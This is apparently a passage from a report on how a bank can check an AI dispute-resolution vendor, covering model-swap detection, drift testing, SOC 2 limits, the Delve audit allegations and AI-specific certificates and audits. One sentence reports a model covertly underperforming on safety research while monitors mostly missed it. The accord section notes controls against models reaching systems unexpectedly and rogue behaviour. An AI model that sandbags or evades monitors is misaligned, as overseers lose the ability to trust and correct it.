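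A retired model's name sometimes keeps working. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because, by the time they ran their tests, requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A vendor that had not read the notices could have kept requesting the old model and received the new one.

### Detecting a swapped model

A supplier could also swap models on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that suppliers have an incentive to do this because customers pay according to the model advertised but see only text, so the supplier can save money by running something cheaper. It might substitute a smaller model, or run the right one with its numbers stored less precisely. It might do so for only some requests, or use the genuine model whenever it recognises a test.

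*Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks whether a service is running the model it claims to by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy given the same prompts. If the two sets differ by more than two sets from one model normally would, the service is probably running something else. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It found that one reseller's answers, sold as coming from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, differed measurably from those of the official models. At the threshold used, a service running the genuine model would still fail about one test in 20. According to the paper, a pass does not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

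Later methods are more accurate or cheaper. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model is likely to answer differently. It detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. Those 16 results are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 17 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the bank's trials, which matters to a deployer considering whether to accuse a supplier of fraud. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests a reseller has diverted to another model.

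According to *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, honest suppliers often apply undocumented settings that change a model's answers, such as a default system prompt or a penalty on repeated words. A difference from the official model's answers therefore doesn't prove that the supplier swapped the model. *API-TAIL* instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would hardly ever give, which are a likely sign that the supplier sends a few requests to a different model.

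Other researchers look for any change in a service over time, which may be more useful to a vendor that trusts its host. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that suppliers may alter a model or the software running it even when customers have fixed the version. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, or parts of words, and chooses from them. By requesting a single word or part of a word with the associated probabilities, the researchers could detect a change as small as one step of further training. But only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, return the probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the answers. It searches for inputs to which a model is about equally likely to give different answers, because a tiny change in the model can shift those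 probabilities. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of its kind.

Most of these tests suit the vendor better than the bank. The bank cannot put arbitrary questions to the model, because the tool accepts only disputes and returns only decisions. It also has no official copy of the tool to compare with the one it uses. But the bank can borrow the idea of testing with inputs that get different answers on different runs. Suppose it finds an old dispute that the tool accepts about half the time, and submits it ten times a day. If nothing has changed, all ten will be rejected by chance on about one day in 1,024. If that happens the day after an update, the bank has good reason to investigate.

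This test shows only that something has changed. Staff would still have to find out whether the tool had become better or worse.

### What the bank could have caught

These methods could easily have found the fault in the dispute example. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 claims a week, 100 of them about misdelivered parcels, and after the update the tool wrongly rejects 60 of those 100.

Rerunning the 300 old disputes on the new version would have exposed the fault before any customer received a letter. The test set has about 15 misdelivered parcels, and the new version would wrongly reject about nine of them. The total score might not change, though. If the old version got 12 disputes wrong and the new one corrects nine of those, both versions score 96 per cent, so the bank has to compare their answers case by case. If the update made the model no better or worse on misdelivered parcels,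 a changed answer would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Nine changes for the worse and none for the better would occur by chance once in 512 tests.

To do this, the bank needs access to the new version before it goes live, which only the vendor can arrange. If the bank already has its answer key, each rerun costs about $2,500. The vendor in the example had at least two weeks' notice of the update, so there was time.

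Submitting borderline disputes every day would probably have caught the fault within a day or two of the update, if some of them involved tracking numbers. Submitting five such disputes ten times each every working day would add 250 claims a week to the usual 2,000. If the vendor pays the developer $40,000 a year for the bank's claims, the extra cost is $5,000 a year. With five disputes, a false alarm would occur about once in 200 working days. The vendor has to provide a way to submit test claims without sending letters to customers.

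The bank can review its own rejections without anyone's permission. Suppose about 20 of the 400 claims the tool normally rejects each week are valid. If staff checked a random sample of 50 rejections each week, they would find two or three mistakes on average, and seven or more in only about one week in 85. After the update, 80 of 460 rejections are wrong. The sample would contain seven or more mistakes about four times in five, so the bank would probably notice in the first week and almost certainly by the end of the second. By then, up to 120 more customers than usual would have received wrong refusals.

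| Check | When the bank notices | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of 300 old disputes | Before the update goes live | $10,000 for the first test, then $2,500 per update |
| Daily borderline disputes | Probably within a day or two | $5,000 a year |
| Review of 50 rejections a week | First or second week | $32,500 a year |
| Count of successful appeals | After the first appeals succeed | Very little |

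The figures are invented, but their order is probably right for most banks. The weekly review is expensive because it takes staff about 12 hours every week, while the rerun is cheap because the bank has already paid for the answers. If the vendor changed models four times in the first year, the reruns and the daily disputes would cost $25,000. That is about a twelfth of a $300,000 annual fee for the tool, so the bank would find it hard to argue that it could not have known.

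A bank with 50 disputes a week would have samples too small to tell a fault from ordinary variation, and the same $10,000 test would protect far fewer customers. Small banks therefore have good reason to share a test set or have their vendor run one for all of them.

### Faults that need the developer's records

Black-box testing can find faults that are fairly common in the bank's own claims, but it is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose a phrase in a merchant's reply makes the model decide for the merchant whatever the evidence, and it appears in one claim in 10,000. The bank would meet it about ten times a year. A random sample of 300 claims would have a 97 per cent chance of containing no example, and a reviewer who came across one would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. The developer may already know of the weakness from its own tests, but the bank cannot find that out from the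 tool's decisions.

The bank also cannot tell whether a model was trained on its test questions, because only the developer knows what the training data contained. If the data included old disputes, or a public benchmark like them, the tool could do better in the trial than on new claims. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason, and Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of theirs. A bank can reduce the problem by testing on recent disputes that have never left its own systems.

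Finding the cause of a fault usually takes records as well as tests. Anthropic's customers could see answers getting worse, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this looked at first like normal variation. Only Anthropic could find out that its systems had sent some requests to the wrong servers. Unless the bank knows the cause, it cannot judge whether a repair will last, or show who was at fault and recover its money.

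Even the developer's records are incomplete. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

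## What a SOC 2 report says about a model

A bank that cannot see a supplier's records may instead rely on someone who has. The vendor of the dispute tool can offer it a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, purchasing departments usually demand the report, sales teams race to get one, and everyone moves on once the vendor hands it over. This makes sense only if the accountant examined whatever the bank is worried about.

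### How a company gets a report

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants, writes the rules for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports. The company that wants a report decides which of its systems to include, writes a description of that system, and lists the commitments it has made to customers. The report must cover security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

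The company also designs its own controls, which are things it does to reduce risks, such as cancelling a departing employee's passwords within three days or having a second engineer approve every change to the software. Its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable, and the accountant examines both. According to a Department of Labor statement (2022), accountants use one set of AICPA criteria for the description and another, the Trust Services Criteria, for the controls.

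Fitzgerald (2026) counts 61 Trust Services Criteria, 33 of them for security, in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. The criteria are general enough to fit a payroll company or a data centre. Each has several "points of focus", which suggest what an accountant might look at, but a company's controls need not address every one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the company and its accountant decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. Two companies can therefore earn clean reports with different controls.

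### One date or a whole year

In a Type 1 examination, the accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a single date. In a Type 2 examination, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, has published a Type 2 report covering 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. A Type 1 report might show a bank that its vendor has a rule requiring approval for every software change, but the bank would need a Type 2 report for evidence that the vendor's staff followed the rule.

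Accountants usually test such a rule on a sample. Suppose a vendor made 200 changes in a year and skipped the approval for 20 of them. An accountant who picks 25 changes at random has about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only two changes lacked approval, the chance falls to about 23 per cent.

A Type 2 report lists the failures found in testing, called exceptions, beside the tests. If other controls made up for a failure, the accountant may still conclude that the company met the criterion. Otherwise, the accountant can qualify the opinion, which means stating that it holds except for a particular problem. A bank that reads only the opinion page will miss the exceptions that the accountant thought tolerable, and one of them may concern the product it is buying.

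The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but less than certainty. It also applies only "in all material respects", so small failures may remain.

### Suppliers, customers and readers

Most vendors depend on other companies to meet their commitments. If a vendor needs another company's controls as well as its own to do so, that company is a "subservice organization", as the accounting firm KSM explains. The vendor can include the supplier's controls in its own report, but then the supplier has to cooperate with the vendor's accountant. The alternative is a "carve-out", in which the vendor names the supplier and lists the kinds of control it assumes the supplier has, and the accountant examines everything else.

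A vendor can also list controls that it expects its customers to have, such as revoking their former employees' access to the system. The accountant's conclusion then assumes that customers have these controls in place.

The accountant restricts use of the report, normally to the company's managers, its current and prospective customers and business partners, their accountants, and regulators, all of whom should know enough about controls to understand it. A bank considering the dispute tool could therefore read the vendor's report, but a cardholder whose claim the tool rejected could not.

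### METR's report on its testing platform

Because of these restrictions, outsiders seldom see a complete report. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests what AI models can do, has published one on its website. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* covers the platform it uses to run those tests. The report is a useful example because the platform exists to measure AI models, yet the accountant had no reason to check whether the measurements are right.

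METR chose security as the only category. Its commitments include restricting access, detecting intruders, scanning for weaknesses, encrypting data and reporting breaches. Choosing security was sensible because developers show METR unreleased models and probably worry most about leaks. METR classes even the existence of such a model as sensitive. But METR made no commitment in this report about the accuracy of its test results, so the accountant had none to examine.

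The accountant, Insight Assurance of Tampa, Florida, judged the design of the controls as of 1 August 2025 and signed its opinion on 16 December. It concluded that the controls would give reasonable assurance if they operated effectively and if AWS, which hosts the platform, applied the controls METR assumed. Insight Assurance tested neither condition. That is normal for a Type 1 report with a carve-out, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the opinion for a finding that the platform was secure.

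METR assumes only two controls at AWS, physical security at the data centres and the destruction of old equipment. It leaves the security criterion on physical access entirely to AWS. METR's report does not include AWS's actual controls, and METR staff check on them by reading AWS's SOC 2 report once a year.

The accountant's work has even less to do with the companies whose models METR tests. METR says the platform connects to major AI providers. Its software list includes Slack, a password manager, OpenAI as an "AI tool", and Hugging Face as a source of models and data. METR treats only AWS as a subservice organization, so the report lists the controls METR assumed at AWS but has no such list for OpenAI.

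METR's rule for changes is fairly strict as written. Staff must authorise, document, test, review and approve a change before it goes live, and the person who approves it cannot be the one who made it. Insight Assurance examined only whether this rule was suitable, which is all a Type 1 examination covers. METR also disclosed that, within four and a half months of the examination date, its main internal service had changed from Vivaria, the older system that the accountant had examined, to Inspect Action.

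Some controls appear several times. METR lists its annual self-assessment under at least five criteria, and its risk management programme under several. The criteria allow this because one activity can serve several purposes, but a long table of controls may therefore describe far fewer activities.

### The vendor's clean report

Suppose the dispute tool's vendor has a Type 2 report for the year to 30 June 2026. The report covers only security, with a clean opinion and no exceptions. The faulty model version arrived during that year. One of the vendor's controls, worded much like METR's, requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve every change.

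When the vendor first set up its cloud account, an engineer proposed leaving automatic model updates on. A colleague tested that the software kept running when the model changed, a manager approved the proposal, and someone filed the ticket. The new version later arrived under that approval, and the host's log recorded the switch. If the accountant picks this change for the sample, they can trace it from the log to a ticket with a test and a manager's approval, so the control passes.

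Depending on how the vendor worded the control, a stricter accountant might treat each new version as a separate change and record an exception because nobody tested this one. But a check that the software still ran could have satisfied that accountant. When the report covers only security, the accountant judges change control by whether it protects the system, and a model that gives too much weight to tracking numbers doesn't give intruders access.

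The vendor carves out its host. It might also carve out the developer, or it might not treat the developer as a subservice organization at all. By KSM's definition, a supplier is a subservice organization only if the vendor needs the supplier's controls to meet a commitment. A vendor that has made no commitment about correct decisions doesn't need the developer's controls over accuracy, so it could list the developer as a software tool, as METR lists OpenAI.

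The bank could try to fill the gap by collecting the other companies' reports, though it would need the vendor's help and, for OpenAI's report, OpenAI's permission. With reports from the vendor, the host and the developer, the bank would know a good deal about passwords, encryption and data centres at the three companies. Even if all three reports were accurate and well done, the bank still would not know how often the tool rejects valid claims, because none of the accountants looked at any disputes.

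The vendor's report could even weaken the bank's position in a dispute over who should pay for the refunds. If the vendor lists "customers review the tool's decisions" among the controls it expects its customers to have, the accountant's conclusion rests on the assumption that the bank does so. The bank in the example sent refusals out automatically, and the vendor could point out that it had told the bank in writing to review them.

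The report also has an end date. A fault that began in September 2026 would fall outside a report for the year to June 2026, and the next report might not arrive until August 2027. Vendors often cover this gap with a "bridge letter", in which their managers state that nothing important has changed. No accountant examines that letter, and a vendor that hadn't noticed the model update would sign it in good faith.

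### The value of security and change control

Accountants can fairly reply that nobody designed the security category to judge a model's decisions, and that what it does cover matters to cardholders. The dispute tool handles their names, addresses, purchases and photographs. A theft of the vendor's files could affect everyone who has ever disputed a charge, whereas a faulty update affects only those who dispute one while it is in use. METR's controls include obtaining a certificate of destruction for each device, and Morgan Stanley could have demanded certificates from the company that took away its hard drives.

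A single report also lets a vendor with ten bank customers answer most of their security questions once. The accountant sees internal records that the vendor would be unlikely to show each bank.

Change control helps even with faults it doesn't prevent. If the vendor keeps a dated record of each model version, the bank can match a rise in successful appeals to a change of version and work out which claims to reopen. Without the record, the bank might have to review a whole year of refusals. An accountant who confirms that the vendor keeps such records therefore helps the cardholder, even without examining the model.

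These are good reasons to ask for the report. None of them is a reason to skip the rerun of old disputes.

### A commitment to accuracy

The processing integrity category is the better answer to the critics. It covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, which sounds much closer to the bank's concern. A vendor could add it to the report and have the accountant examine whether the dispute tool decides claims correctly.

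The accountant would examine accuracy only against the vendor's commitments. Many software companies could reasonably read "accurate" to mean that the system doesn't lose or alter data. In that sense, a tool that receives a claim intact, applies the model, and records its answer without error has processed the claim accurately, even if the answer is wrong.

In the testing example, the tool handles 2,000 claims a week. After the update, it wrongly refuses 80 valid ones, including 60 of the 100 about misdelivered parcels. Suppose it also wrongly accepts ten. The table shows how the vendor would do against four possible commitments.

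| The vendor's commitment | What the accountant would look at | Result after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Keep claims secure | Access, encryption and logs | Met |
| Decide every claim within a day | Times of receipt and decision | Met |
| Decide 95 per cent of all claims correctly | The vendor's accuracy checks | Met, at 95.5 per cent |
| Decide 95 per cent of each type of claim correctly | The same checks, by type of dispute | Missed, at no more than 40 per cent for misdelivered parcels |

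Only the last commitment exposes the fault. A sales team would most like to make the third, because it sounds strict but allows 100 wrong decisions a week.

An accountant could audit the vendor's testing without becoming an expert in card disputes. The vendor would keep a test set like the bank's, rerun it before accepting a new model version, and stop the update if the results for any type of claim fell below the standard. The accountant would check that the vendor had done this for every version, that two people had separately judged each old dispute, and that the vendor had acted on bad results. The accountant could also rerun a sample. Accountants are good at checking whether people followed a procedure and kept honest records.

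The cost would be modest if banks shared it. Suppose each rerun costs the vendor $15,000 and the accountant charges another $20,000 a year to examine the process. With one model update a year and ten bank customers, each bank's share is $3,500, about a third of the price of its own first test. Four updates a year would raise that share to $8,000.

Vendors have little reason to volunteer accuracy commitments, however. A vendor that promises 95 per cent accuracy for each type of claim may have to show customers a report with exceptions, while a competitor that promises only security shows a clean one. A purchasing manager who compares opinion pages will prefer the competitor. The bank can correct this by asking for the accuracy commitment in its contract and by treating an exception that the vendor found and fixed as better evidence than a report that does not cover accuracy.

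### The allegations against Delve

This section has so far assumed that the vendor's accountant is competent and honest. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sold automated help with SOC 2 and other compliance work, of faking much of that work. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions that audit firms then approved without real examination, and told clients they were fully compliant when they had skipped major requirements. Delve was backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young technology companies, and had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million.

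According to The American Bazaar, DeepDelver claimed to work at a former client of Delve and to have pooled resources with others who were unhappy with the service. The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports were identical, down to the same missing word. The allegations also include conclusions written before the observation period had ended and controls marked as effective without evidence.

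Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to the business magazine Inc. This defence has some merit, because the AICPA's standards dictate much of an auditor's opinion and honest reports share long passages. METR's Type 1 report contains a phrase meant for Type 2 reports, "throughout the period August 1, 2025", though it refers to a single day. The error probably came from a template and has no bearing on whether Insight Assurance did its work. Accountants who copied the same document and then did a proper examination could still produce identical opinions, even with identical typing errors.

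Templates cannot explain why conclusions were allegedly written before the examination period ended. In a Type 2 examination, the accountant tests what a company did over a period, so a conclusion written before the period ended could not be based on the tests it describes. If the leaked drafts were only templates waiting for results, Delve could show that the conclusions changed when auditors found problems. Among 259 companies, some should have had a late access review or an unapproved change. Identical conclusions for all of them suggest that either the companies were remarkably disciplined or the auditors did very little testing.

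Delve has since left Y Combinator, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. Inc. reports that clients including the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to competitors. These events show that Delve lost the confidence of people who dealt with it, but they don't prove the allegations, which come from an anonymous source with a grievance.

The price might have made a careful buyer suspicious. Captain Compliance reports that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that could include a Type 2 report, certification to the ISO 27001 security standard, and help with American health privacy rules. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, $15,000 would pay for 75 hours of work on all three, with nothing left for Delve's software or profit.

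The vendors that bought these packages may also be victims, since a small company could have believed it had passed an audit and given the report to its customers in good faith. IANS Research notes that the affected companies include AI start-ups and businesses that handle the health information of millions of Americans. Workplace Privacy Report, a blog on employment and data law, concludes that firms should reconsider how they use SOC 2 reports when checking suppliers, however the Delve affair ends.

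### Who checks the accountant

The vendor chooses the accountant and pays the fee, but the bank relies on the report. The auditor of a listed company is in a similar position, but a public regulator inspects the auditor's work. Supervision of SOC 2 work comes mostly from the accounting profession itself.

Companies that sell compliance software, such as Delve, collect a client's evidence and may also introduce the client to an accounting firm. An accountant who gets most new clients from one such company has a reason not to criticise the evidence its software produces. The software is a problem when the company that sells it has influence over the accountant's income or conclusions. Using it is not a bad sign in itself, since METR lists a compliance platform among its tools.

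Accountants have warned that a push for high volumes may reduce quality and objectivity, according to "Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility" in the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine. The AICPA has published ethics guidance on accountants' dealings with software providers, covering conflicts of interest, advertising, referrals and audit evidence. It also clarified its independence rules for this type of work, effective 15 June 2026. On its *System and Organization Controls* web page, it urges companies and accounting firms to evaluate SOC services thoroughly.

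The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board published drafts of revised attestation standards, which govern SOC 2 examinations, in February and March 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. Clearer standards may help conscientious accountants, but the existing ones already require independence and sufficient evidence. If the allegations against Delve are true, the people involved ignored rules that were clear enough.

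Peer review could do more to catch mass-produced SOC 2 reports. American accounting firms that do attestation work must have another firm review its quality, normally every three years. The AICPA has now given these reviewers guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Reviewers read only a selection of a firm's reports, so they could miss a few bad ones, but they could easily detect mass production. If 493 of 494 reports are nearly the same, a reviewer could see the problem by comparing any two of those 493.

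An accounting firm can issue many reports between peer reviews, and a review finding comes too late for the banks that have already relied on them. Banks can do some checking themselves. They can ask for the firm's latest peer review report, confirm that the firm is licensed, and check whether the description fits the product they are buying. A bank that has reports on several vendors from one accounting firm can also compare them. These checks take an afternoon and might reveal a fake, but even a genuine report would probably be about security rather than the model.

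### The proposed criteria for 2027

The AICPA is rewriting the Trust Services Criteria, which would address AI at some length for the first time. It announced the draft on 28 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points of focus on AI governance, monitoring of models, prompt manipulation (tricking a model with crafted instructions), data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), training data, the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027.

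The draft would cut the criteria from 61 to 50 but keep the five categories. Fitzgerald calls it the first substantive rewrite since 2017 and cites an analysis that found AI in 17 of the 50 criteria, including 12 of the 20 that apply to security. She writes for Secureframe, which sells compliance software and benefits if companies start preparing early, but her account of the draft is more detailed than the news reports.

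Three of the changes are directly relevant to the dispute tool. Change management would grow from one criterion to three, which Fitzgerald reads as a sign of more specific expectations about how companies authorise, test and approve changes. An accountant might then be less willing to accept an old approval of automatic updates as approval of every later version. Vendor management would include a point of focus on evaluating third-party components, which the AICPA defines broadly enough to include AI models and the interfaces through which software calls them. That would make it harder for a company to list a model developer as an ordinary vendor without evaluating the model. Processing integrity would gain points of focus on AI in a system's inputs, processing and outputs.

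Under these criteria, the accountant would have a clear basis for asking the vendor which model it uses, how it evaluated the model, and how it would notice a change in the model's behaviour. The vendor that left automatic updates on would have found some of these questions hard to answer well. KPMG is already preparing accountants and their clients to decide when AI is relevant to an examination and how it affects the system description.

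But under the draft, the vendor's report could still omit the fault. The AI provisions are points of focus, which a company doesn't have to meet one by one, and the AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI. Processing integrity also remains optional. A vendor that chose security alone would face questions about who could tamper with its model, but could still avoid any commitment about whether the model was right. Standards written for AI go further in some respects, but a bank would have to ask for them separately.

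The AICPA also proposes to update the criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Banks that comment on the drafts could press for vendors to name the foundation model in each product and to state whether its version can change without the bank's approval. A vendor could do this in two sentences. With that disclosure, the bank in the example would have learned before signing that the model it tested might not be the one it would use a year later.

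If the AICPA adopts the new criteria, they will apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could use them earlier. A vendor whose Type 2 period is calendar year 2028 would provide its first report under the new criteria in early 2029. Until then, most banks will receive reports based on the 2017 criteria, whose points of focus were last revised in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

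## Certificates and audits aimed at AI itself

The dispute tool's vendor could hold a clean SOC 2 report because its accountant had no reason to look at how the tool decides claims. Several newer certificates and audits deal with AI directly. For some, assessors look at how a company manages its AI. For others, they check particular controls, and for a few, they put questions to a named version of a model and mark the answers. Only this testing gives direct evidence about a model's decisions, but the results apply to the version tested, while a well-run management process can outlast many versions.

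### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation governs its AI. Developers, vendors and deployers can seek certification. An annex lists 38 controls, including assessing a system's effects on people, testing it before release, monitoring it in use, and agreeing responsibilities with suppliers and customers. A company can leave out controls if it gives reasons.

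An outside certification body reviews the company's documents, then visits to check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. AWS announced a certificate in 2024 that covers Bedrock among other services, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. A vendor that runs one of Anthropic's models on Bedrock can therefore truthfully tell the bank that both suppliers have certified AI management systems.

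Neither certificate would have prevented the dispute fault. The auditors checked whether each company had a process for finding and handling the risks of its AI, not whether a given version weighs evidence well. The developer in the example could have followed such a process perfectly and still released the new version.

Certifying the vendor would have been more likely to expose the problem. An auditor who asked how the vendor tests new models might have learned that the host could replace the model before anyone tested the new one, and could have insisted on a fix. But this depends on which products the auditor examines. If the vendor sells eight products that use AI and the auditor has time to trace two in detail, the dispute tool has a one in four chance of being among them.

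The bank could also apply the standard to itself. Its auditor would ask who monitors the dispute tool and what would make that person stop it. Bank supervisors already ask similar questions, but retailers and employers have no such supervisor, so a certification audit may be the only time an outsider asks.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance for cloud services, released a more detailed set of controls in 2025. Its AI Controls Matrix contains 243 controls in 18 areas and divides responsibility for them among the host, the model's developer, the company that builds the application, and the customer. Accompanying guidelines describe the evidence an auditor should look for. A supplier can answer a questionnaire based on the matrix and publish its answers in the Alliance's online registry.

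The audit guidelines advise customers not to rely on provider audits alone, even though the organisation behind them helps providers advertise their controls. Because the matrix divides the work, an audit of the host covers only the host's share. A bank that collects a perfect report from every supplier still has its own share to check.

The vendor's answers to the questionnaire would probably not have exposed the dispute fault, because the vendor had a procedure for approving changes and would have honestly said so. A bank that worked through the customer's part of the guidelines might have done better, since it would have had to write down who tests a new model version before it goes live. In the example nobody had that job, and a blank entry in a spreadsheet could have easily revealed the gap.

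### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 adds tests of the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. It covers data protection, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor checks the vendor's controls, and outside testers try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by revealing private data, inventing facts or using its tools without permission. The certificate lasts a year, and the testers must repeat the main tests at least every three months.

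Repeated testing suits a product whose model can change during the year. But the testers would have caught the dispute fault only if they had tried the tool on card disputes. The tool gave too much weight to a real tracking number, so tests for leaks or invented facts would have missed the fault.

If the testers had included old disputes with known answers, some of them about misdelivered parcels, they would have found the fault in the next round. But an update that arrives at a random point between quarterly tests goes untested for six and a half weeks on average. At the earlier testing example's rate of 60 extra wrong refusals a week, about 390 more customers would have lost valid claims by then. A test triggered by the update itself would have prevented those losses.

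The insurance business creates an incentive to improve this standard that the other standards lack. An insurer that covers certified agents loses money when the tests miss an expensive fault, so it has a reason to keep updating the tests to catch whatever goes wrong in practice. The incentive is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk. It also applies only to losses that the policies cover, which may not include refunds that a bank already owed its customers.

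### Auditors with access to the developer's records

Testing a finished product does not show what its developer already knows, so some researchers propose independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, published one such proposal in January 2026. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information, verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. The proposal sets out four levels of audit, from a time-limited examination of one system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

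Auditors with this access could find some faults that a deployer would almost certainly miss, such as the rare phrase in merchants' replies that makes the model decide for the merchant. If the developer's staff had recorded the weakness, an auditor could read the record and ask why the company hadn't told its customers. The developer had no such record of the dispute fault. Its results showed an improvement, so an auditor working from them would have had no reason to try the vendor's instructions. Auditors looking for catastrophic risks would also be right not to examine card disputes.

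### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

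The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

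Little is public about the January standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes them as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, although the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones.

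The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is awkward because an auditor needs criteria to audit against. If the developer writes the criteria, the audit will resemble a SOC 2 examination, in which the company chooses the commitments that the accountant checks.

The accord also addresses risks very different from card disputes. Mascellino lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among them, and links the wording about unintended access to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, began work in October by telling developers to report rogue behaviour by their models. These controls are not designed to stop a model from relying too heavily on tracking numbers, so an audit of them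 would have missed the fault.

The auditors will report to the developer's board, so a vendor will learn the results only if the developer shares them. Amazon and Microsoft, the main hosts in the earlier examples, did not sign the accord, and it does not cover what happens to a model between the developer and the bank.

### The proposed certificate for bank suppliers

An American proposal comes closer to the bank's problem. The FDIC wants an independent body to set standards for companies that supply banks and certify those that meet them. It has worked on the plan with seven trade groups, including the four that wrote the May 2026 report on third-party risk, according to the law firm Clark Hill's note *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). A draft term sheet dated 21 July, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026),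 calls the body BISDO and its certificate RAMP, short for Risk-Assessed, Manageable Partnerships.

BISDO would write standards or adopt existing ones, such as ISO/IEC's. An independent assessor that met BISDO's requirements would examine a supplier, or one of its products, against a standard and write a report. RAMP would use the report to decide whether to issue a certificate. A registry would list the certificate's status and might also show its scope, standard, dates and limitations. Banks could then share one set of evidence instead of each sending its own questionnaire, as they do today.

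Assessors could do more than review paperwork. The draft mentions software testing, technical validation and reviews of complaints, and allows for help from specialist testing firms and university laboratories. A certificate could cover a whole company, a product or a single model. In principle, a RAMP certificate for the dispute tool could be based on a test with several thousand old disputes. That would depend on the standard, and BISDO has not yet decided which standards come first.

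Participation would be voluntary for both suppliers and banks. Examiners would not fault a bank for hiring an uncertified supplier or keeping one whose certificate had lapsed. The draft describes the certificate as a "green light to consider" a supplier, which would be most useful to small banks that lack the staff to compare several.

### Protection for the purchase only

Under the draft, examiners would accept a bank's reliance on the certificate as due diligence for taking on the supplier and integrating the certified technology, and the agencies would not take action against the bank over that decision. After that, the bank would be responsible for managing the supplier, and the certificate would not be a safe harbour (a protection from enforcement) if it managed the supplier badly. Another passage rules out a safe harbour of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to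 take action over the purchase, since that promise is in effect a safe harbour.

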